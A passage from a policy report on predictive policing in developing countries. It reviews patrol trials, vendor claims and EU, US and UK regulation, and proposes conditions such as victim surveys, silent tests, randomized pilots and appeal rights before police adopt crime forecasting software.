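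Part of the gap between these trials and PADO may come from the amount of patrol. If six visits a day was double the usual level, Bogotá's streets got around 45 extra minutes a day, while PADO added almost 110 minutes to each cell. This comparison is rough because a street and a 200-meter cell differ in size. PADO officers also got extra pay, had their own supervisors and did not have to answer routine calls. But some of the gap could be bias in the PADO estimate, because PADO, unlike the Colombian trials, was not randomized.

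The reviews of hot spots policing in rich countries are therefore probably too optimistic for a city with similar problems. They also contain little evidence about what happens when the patrols themselves are dangerous. Blair and Weintraub's working paper, *Military Policing Exacerbates Crime and Human Rights Abuses*, evaluated intensive patrols by soldiers on randomly chosen blocks in crime hot spots in Cali, Colombia, and concluded that the patrols had made both crime and abuse worse. The 2023 journal version was more cautious and reported little evidence that the patrols reduced crime or made people safer. Even when a forecast chooses the block, the harm depends on who patrols it and whether anyone punishes them for abuse.

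### Do police carry out the programs they agree to?

If distrust keeps victims from reporting, a government could try to build trust first. Blair and colleagues tested the most popular way to do so, community policing, in which officers walk the neighborhood, hold public meetings and try to solve the problems residents raise. The police adopted it in 516 randomly chosen areas, home to about 9 million people, across the six places in the earlier table. The researchers then surveyed 18,382 residents and 874 officers.

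Trust did not rise, residents did not cooperate more with the police, and crime did not fall in any of the six places. Across all six, the 95 percent interval for crime victimization ran from a fall of 0.078 standard deviations to a rise of 0.047. The researchers describe this as ruling out even very small effects. But a fall of 0.078 standard deviations in burglary alone would cut the share of people burgled from 16 percent, the rate in the Pakistani site, to about 13 percent. That would be a useful reduction, so the trials don't show that community policing had no effect.

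The studies are much more informative about how the police behaved. The forces had volunteered, and the researchers expected them to be a best case. Officers held many meetings with residents, but foot patrols barely increased. In Pakistan, the police followed up on fewer than a quarter of the problems that residents chose at the meetings, and by law they could not act on some common ones, such as domestic abuse. Officers there moved to a new post about once a month. In Uganda, senior commanders put little effort into the project and had limited control over local stations.

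A forecasting program needs commanders to stay interested and officers to patrol the places it flags, and the trials give little reason to expect either. Shreveport's program broke down in much the same way despite having far more money per officer. But patrolling a street corner is simpler than solving a neighborhood's problems, and Montevideo's police managed it once they had a dedicated unit, extra pay and GPS monitoring. Uruguay had advantages that Liberia and rural Uganda lack, including the radios and computer systems that made the monitoring possible.

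In Uganda, recorded crime rose in the areas with community policing, although residents were no more likely to say that they had been victims. Blair and colleagues suspect that people had started to report more crime. If so, anyone who judged the program by police records alone would have wrongly concluded that it caused crime, and forecasting software that used those records would have sent patrols to the places where people had begun reporting more.

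### What vendors offer instead

Companies can offer before-and-after figures where evidence is lacking. The Standard CIO's *Montevideo disminuye delincuencia con avanzado sistema de videovigilancia* (2015) describes a camera system that the technology company SONDA installed in Montevideo, with software that detects unusual behavior and alerts the police. The article credits the system with cutting crime by 49 percent across Uruguay and by 60 percent in Ciudad Vieja, the capital's old town.

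The national figure is not believable, because cameras in part of one city can't halve crime in a whole country. According to Chainey and Estévez-Soto, robberies and thefts in Montevideo rose by at least 10 percent a year for almost a decade before PADO began in 2016. The city accounted for about four fifths of Uruguay's recorded robberies in 2015, so a national fall on that scale would have shown up in Montevideo's figures.

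A controlled study by Munyo and Rossi gives a lower estimate. They compared the parts of Montevideo where police monitored cameras to an area outside the city, and found about 20 percent less crime in the monitored parts. The cameras they studied may have belonged to a different system. A 20 percent fall is still large, so the exaggeration is unnecessary as well as misleading.

Some vendor figures are probably accurate but do not measure a product's effect on crime. SoundThinking (2025) says that residents reported only about 28 percent of the confirmed gunfire that its sensors detected in two areas of Montevideo in 2024 to the emergency number. If so, the police received no call about most of the gunfire there, which is useful to know where reporting is low. But the figure does not show that the sensors prevented any shootings, and in Chicago they had no measurable effect on shootings.

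Buyers and the public have little other information to rely on. SocialTIC's *Intrusive intelligence* (2026) describes the market for police surveillance technology in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay as poorly documented and opaque, with purchases only partly visible in public records. Chile's police have a crime prediction system that marks "red zones" on a map. A critical study of the system by Derechos Digitales (2022), a Latin American digital rights group, treats police work as the source of the data. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) examines the purchase of surveillance technology in Argentina alongside policies to restrict protest. It describes Buenos Aires's use of facial recognition to find fugitives as mass surveillance without oversight.

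Uruguay tested its policing software and measured its patrols better than most rich countries did, but the Pulitzer Center's *Tech Anxiety* (2026) reports that dozens of the country's public institutions are developing or using AI without a clear legal framework.

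## What oversight should come before deployment there?

The European Union's AI law is the most comprehensive model for a government without rules of its own, but it covers few of the police tools described so far, and its requirements for high-risk police systems don't start until December 2027.

### What the EU's ban covers

The AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of the person's traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

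The word "solely" narrows the ban a great deal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give an example of illegal use, in which a police force predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. A system is legal if it supports a human decision already based on verifiable facts about a crime, such as a judge's decision on whether to detain someone before trial. Any other information a force adds to a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that nobody can escape the ban by adding a token fact.

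The ban also does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, unless the software then uses a neighborhood's score to rate someone who lives there. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, adds that the ban does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security.

Chicago's list would probably have fallen outside the ban, which covers only predictions of who will offend. The city's first model estimated who would be killed. It did use links between people in much the same way as one of the Commission's examples of a system likely to be illegal, which scores children partly on their links to siblings and friends with high scores. The list would have counted as a legal but high-risk system, unless a regulator decided that police were really using it to look for offenders.

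The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under it.

### What the EU asks of high-risk systems

Police systems that score individuals but fall outside the ban count as high-risk. Forces that use them will have to assign trained staff who understand the system's limits and have the authority to overrule it or switch it off. The Act also sets duties on risk management, data quality, monitoring and assessing effects on people's rights. None of these duties requires evidence that a tool reduces crime.

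The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a Commission page for organizations that have to comply, sorts examples into those inside and outside the high-risk category:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Scoring a victim's risk of further domestic violence | Mapping where burglaries are likely |
| Scoring a detained teenager's risk of reoffending | Detecting gunshots |
| Picking out possible suspects from personal data | Reading license plates to find particular vehicles |
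| Flagging people as possible extremists from their posts | Linking crimes into series, if the forecasts don't concern a particular person |

These examples follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the final version may differ. PredPol and HunchLab would both fall in the right-hand column, so the Act sets no testing requirement for the kind of forecast that police have bought most often.

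*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards that developers need were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A police force that starts using a scoring tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it until August 2030 without meeting the new requirements.

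In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendment from the other side, arguing that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mainly gave Brussels more time.

One Dutch case shows what can go wrong in the meantime. The Commission's guidelines on the ban cite OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, as an example of the opportunities such systems bring. The Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation has since found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix OxRec or stop using it. The ban did not apply because people on probation already have convictions.

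The Act covers AI that companies sell or agencies use in the EU, so a European company can still sell a banned tool to police in Africa or Latin America.

### American and British rules

In the United States, the main limit on police stops is the Fourth Amendment, which requires an officer to have "reasonable suspicion". Courts judge this from all the circumstances together and have refused to set a numerical threshold for it. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop that courts will therefore probably accept a forecast as one more circumstance, alongside tips and an officer's own observations.

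In 2024 the White House set baseline protections for AI used by federal agencies. In April 2025 it replaced them with a memo on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. The memo told agencies to test such systems before use, monitor them and give people a way to appeal, though senior officials could waive these requirements. The memo did not apply to city and county police, who ran nearly all the American programs in this record.

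Local rules fill some of that gap. Santa Cruz bans predictive policing software unless the council finds that it meets a scientific standard. Since 2018, Oakland, California, has required police to get council approval before acquiring surveillance technology and to report on its use every year. These rules depend on councils being willing to turn down their own police.

British rules are mostly voluntary. Since December 2024, central government departments have had to publish records of how they use algorithms, but police forces are not required to. Jorgensen and colleagues found that only two police records had appeared by 2025. They also discuss DASH, a checklist for judging the danger to victims of domestic abuse. In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommended replacing it with a more accurate one. Three years later, 20 of 39 forces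 still used DASH.

British courts have not filled the gap either. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to London's policy on live facial recognition, because it judged that the policy put enough limits on officers.

Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the British civil liberties group, calls for an independent regulator to enforce seven other demands. Police would have to disclose the AI they use, obey binding limits on its data, train officers and keep a traceable record of each decision. Each decision would have a named person responsible, and anyone affected would have the right to know and to challenge it. Independent testing would be compulsory before use, and systems found unsafe or discriminatory would be banned. Liberty does not ask for proof that a system works, so a harmless but ineffective tool could pass.

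### Seven conditions, in order

The rules above were written mainly to protect rights. Those protections are necessary, but given the failures described so far, deployment should also require good data and evidence of benefit.

| Condition | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| A legal basis and a written police response | Chicago's commanders received 426 names and no plan |
| A check of police records against a victim survey | In the Bogotá simulation, the district with the most victims got a fifth of the hot spots it should have had |
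| A silent test against a simple crime count | Palo Alto tried PredPol for three years and learned nothing new |
| A randomized pilot | Philadelphia's trial was too small to detect even a large effect reliably |
| Published logs | Two systems in Los Angeles gave totally different figures for patrol time |
| An expiry date | Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND found no benefit |
| Notice and appeal | Residents of Pasco County had to sue to stop the visits |

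The early steps come first because they are cheap and a city can stop after any of them without having exposed anyone to extra policing. The last three must be ready by the day the pilot starts.

### A law and a written response

Joh calls the gap between a forecast and what officers do about it the "handoff problem". For instance, an officer might keep returning to an area because the software flagged it several times last year. The software isn't meant to be used that way, but nobody has told the officer.

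For a place forecast, a written response would name the crimes, the hours, the length of each visit and the unit that makes it. The soldiers' patrols in Cali suggest that the choice of unit matters a lot. The rules should also forbid officers from counting a forecast as a reason to stop someone, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson argued at the National Academies workshop.

A list of people needs tighter rules on what officers may do with a name, who else may see it and when the police must delete it. Chicago's scores ended up in arrest reports and with the county sheriff because no such limits existed.

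A legislature or city council should pass these rules. Where it won't, an interior ministry could issue them, but that ministry also runs the police and can change the rules when they become inconvenient. A development bank could require a published protocol before it pays for the software. That might improve what officers do, but it would not give residents anything to enforce in court.

Residents should have a say in the rules before the purchase. The British workshop that Jorgensen and colleagues ran offers a method. Mixed groups rated each use of AI and wrote down their conditions for it. For hot spot maps, they objected to using arrest data and to making arrests the goal. They also asked whether each tool worked and who would benefit, although the organizers had asked only about racial bias.

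The researchers warn that other countries should not adopt the ratings. Most British police officers do not routinely carry guns, so a mistaken stop is less likely to end in a death. The community representatives were also already willing to work with the police. Even so, some needed encouragement to speak, unlike officers who knew no more about AI than they did. Where people fear the police, organizers would first have to hold meetings without officers.

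### A victim survey

A national statistics office is the obvious choice to run the survey. Police should not run it, because people who don't trust them enough to report a robbery won't tell them about it in an interview either. Some cities already have a usable survey, such as the one Bogotá's chamber of commerce runs.

The survey's size limits what it can measure. Estimating a reporting rate of about 20 percent to within five percentage points requires interviewing roughly 250 victims. If 15 percent of residents were victims in the past year, that means about 1,650 interviews in each district. Covering Bogotá's 19 districts would take more than 31,000 interviews, three times as many as in the existing survey. Merging the districts into five or six zones would reduce the total to around 10,000.

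A survey of that size can't correct a forecast street by street. Police could still use it to set the number of patrols in each zone, and use the forecast only to choose streets within the zone. This would remove the largest errors, like the one in Usaquén, but streets where few people report crime would still get too few patrols compared with their neighbors.

A city could measure serious violence without a survey, because hospitals treat stabbing and shooting victims who never call the police, and mortuaries record deaths. Jorgensen and colleagues note that police, hospital and ambulance records together can identify lasting hot spots of violence. No such substitute exists for street robbery without injury, and many burglaries would also be missed.

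The same check should cover the model's input data. At the workshop, Ferguson argued for leaving out crimes that officers discover themselves, along with disorder and quality-of-life offenses. Identifying the crimes that officers discovered requires a record of who reported each crime, so a force that cannot supply this record is not ready to use the software.

### A silent test with the data in other hands

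A silent test needs crime records, which the police control. The simplest safeguard is an escrowed copy, meaning one that a third party holds and uses only for agreed purposes. It could work like this:

1. The police send a copy of new crime records to a university or statistics office every week, without names and with each address replaced by a map box.
2. The vendor submits its forecast for the coming week before the week starts.
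3. The third party makes its own forecast by counting the past year's crimes in each box.
4. After a few months, it publishes how many crimes each forecast caught.

The Portland challenge worked on the same principle. Because each escrowed copy is dated, the third party would also notice if police later deleted or reclassified records to make the software look good.

The city should not buy the software if the simple count does as well, because the count already provides the map it needs at almost no cost. If the software does better, the test still shows only that it is better at finding crimes that victims report, which is why the survey comes first.

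The police may refuse to share the data, as nearly all American departments did when The Markup asked for patrol records. A buyer has the most power before it signs, so the contract should make payment depend on delivery of the weekly copy. Jim Bueermann, the former police chief, told the National Academies workshop that chiefs often lack the expertise to understand technical contracts, and suggested that the US government draft model agreements on data use. A development bank that lends to several countries could draft such agreements for all of them.

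### A pilot that could show the software failed

The pilot should test the effect the vendor claims. Detecting a 10 percent fall in crime takes about 1,500 recorded crimes in the comparison group, or 2,850 in all, if the two groups are otherwise alike. If an area has ten robberies a day and victims report 60 percent of them, police record six a day and the pilot takes about 16 months. If victims report only 20 percent, it takes nearly four years.

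A larger claimed effect is easier to test. Detecting a 20 percent fall takes only about 350 crimes in the comparison group, so even with two recorded robberies a day the pilot would take less than a year. If the vendor then argues that the pilot missed a smaller effect, the city can ask why the vendor advertised a larger one.

The best design for a weak police force is probably the daily randomization used in Los Angeles, with the simple count in place of the analyst's map. Reported crime can rise as relations with police improve, a problem that the criminologist Charlotte Gill raised at the National Academies workshop and that Uganda may have had. If the map changes daily and residents don't know which one is in use, any such rise should affect both kinds of day equally.

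The evaluator should publish the main outcome measure and the method of analysis before the first patrol, to avoid the doubts that multiple analyses raised in Shreveport and Baden-Württemberg. The evaluator should have no financial tie to the vendor and no part in designing the program, unlike the firm that evaluated Operation LASER.

Jens Ludwig, an economist at the University of Chicago, wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to weigh the costs and benefits of police technology, and several other speakers at the workshop made similar proposals. A small country is unlikely to build such an agency, but a regional body could serve several countries. The Inter-American Development Bank and CAF have already published results from patrol trials in Latin America, but a bank's own project staff should not evaluate software that the bank paid for. A local university working with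 a foreign one would be better, since the local researchers know the city and the foreign ones have less to fear from its government.

Joh warned the workshop against treating police technology as something to try out on the public. That is a strong objection to testing a list of suspects, because the people listed by mistake suffer the harm. It is a much weaker objection to a pilot where the same streets would get police under either map. For lists of people, the only pilots worth running are those that offer help and keep the names from the police, as Chicago's READI program did.

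### Logs, an expiry date and an appeal

Police should publish the time they spend in each area, the number of stops, the reason for each stop and its outcome, as well as arrests and complaints. Sociologist Sarah Brayne told the workshop that data-driven policing produces a lot of information about the police themselves, such as how often they stop residents of an area, but that it helps only if independent researchers or an oversight agency can get it.

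Logs also help keep the model accurate. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the danger to victims of domestic violence, does not record what police did to protect them. If officers protect a woman in great danger and nothing happens to her, the records look as if she had been safe, and the model learns to underestimate the danger in similar cases.

Outsiders can rebuild part of a missing log. A radio supplier may hold GPS data, an ombudsman can collect complaints, and the victim survey can ask people whether police have stopped them. The survey is too small to show what happened on one street, and it can't connect a stop to the forecast that led to it. Only officers can record that connection, and they have to do it at the time.

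An expiry date is much easier to arrange. The authorization and the contract could both end after two years and be renewed only if the published pilot found a benefit. A new version of the software would have to pass the silent test again. If a legislature won't set an expiry date, a finance ministry can refuse to renew the contract, or a lender can pay in stages.

Funding conditions do not always work. Chicago's grant ran out without producing the evaluation it was partly meant to pay for. The lender should hold back part of the money until the evaluator's report is public.

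Notice and appeal matter most for lists of people. Anyone on a list should get a letter explaining why, what police may do as a result and how to challenge it. Andrea Headley, a public policy scholar, told the workshop that no legal mechanism existed for correcting errors in a forecast or challenging its findings. Letters could warn the targets of a secret investigation, which needs its own legal controls, but Chicago's home visits were supposed to warn people.

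The lawsuit in Pasco County took almost four years to reach a settlement, even though US courts are well funded. Where courts are slower, an ombudsman, a human rights commission or a data protection authority could hear appeals instead. The rules could require police to remove any name they had not justified within 30 days, so that delay would not keep people on the list.

For place forecasts, notice could mean publishing the patrol areas after a few months, with an office that takes complaints from people who live there.

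### Which conditions have no substitute

Outsiders can do most of the testing. A statistics office can run the survey, a university can score the silent test and analyze the pilot, and a lender can enforce the expiry date. They need the crime records and some cooperation from commanders, but they don't need the police to be trustworthy in general.

Three conditions depend on the state, because only it can make a legal limit binding on an officer, force the police to keep honest records of stops or order them to remove a name. Donors can ask for all three, but their influence ends with the project. Speaking about the United States, Bueermann warned the workshop that without major institutional change, police culture would prevail over the best science wherever the two conflicted.

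Because of this division, outsiders in a country with weak institutions could find out fairly reliably whether a tool works and still be unable to protect anyone from its misuse. The risk is far greater for lists than for maps, because a list identifies specific people for officers to visit.

### Should governments wait?

Some campaigners want governments to withhold these tools until oversight exists. The best argument for waiting is that cities would lose very little, since neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Montevideo one found a clear advantage for software over analysts. A city that waits two years can still patrol its hot spots, as Montevideo did with its dedicated patrols.

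Waiting also protects people when promised oversight is never put in place. The EU has already postponed its own requirements for police systems, and Los Angeles and Chicago used their programs for years without the records needed to judge them. Once a force has bought a system, trained its officers and announced a success, the pressure to evaluate it disappears. Where officers can abuse people without punishment, any tool that sends more of them to the same streets may lead to more abuse.

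The opposing case compares predictive tools with the policing a city already has. Joh argued for this comparison at the National Academies workshop, noting that officers have always relied heavily on their own discretion. In Delhi, the prejudices of the people who answered emergency calls shaped the police response before any software drew a map. Unlike a sergeant's hunch, a forecast can be audited, because it can be saved, scored and compared with where the victims were. Some groups at the British workshop also considered existing policing, asking whether AI would reduce officers' bias or make it worse.

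Delay can also lead to more deaths in cities with a lot of violence. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, told the workshop that the demand for validation should be weighed against the urgency of the threat. It is also somewhat unfair to hold poorer countries to standards that Los Angeles and Chicago never met. A country that must build strong institutions before testing anything may wait decades, whereas a well-run pilot could leave it with a victim survey and a habit of publishing data.

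Supporters of the tools are right that discretion is biased and that nobody measures it, but the remedy they describe comes from keeping records, which a city can do without a forecast. It can choose patrol areas by counting last year's robberies, publish the rule, track the patrols by GPS and check the results against a survey. This would provide every benefit of transparency using only a spreadsheet and some radios. The argument from urgency likewise supports more patrols at hot spots, which don't require a forecast either.

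A police force could therefore reasonably run a silent test of place forecasts as soon as someone outside the force holds the data, and a pilot once the written response and the logs are in place. But there is no evidence that lists of people protect anyone, and the conditions that would limit their harm are the three that have no substitute. Governments that can't meet those conditions should not allow police to use such lists.

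A city can also give the forecast to someone other than the police. Renée Cummings, a data ethics specialist, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that a prediction carries little risk if the response is better lighting or a cleaned-up park. In Newark, New Jersey, a Rutgers University project mapped where gun violence was concentrated. Residents discussed why so much of it happened around small corner shops and interviewed owners and customers, and the project installed lights. Some kinds of violent crime then fell, according to a workshop speaker. The neighborhood has better lighting whether or not the lights caused the drop, which nobody can establish without a comparison area.
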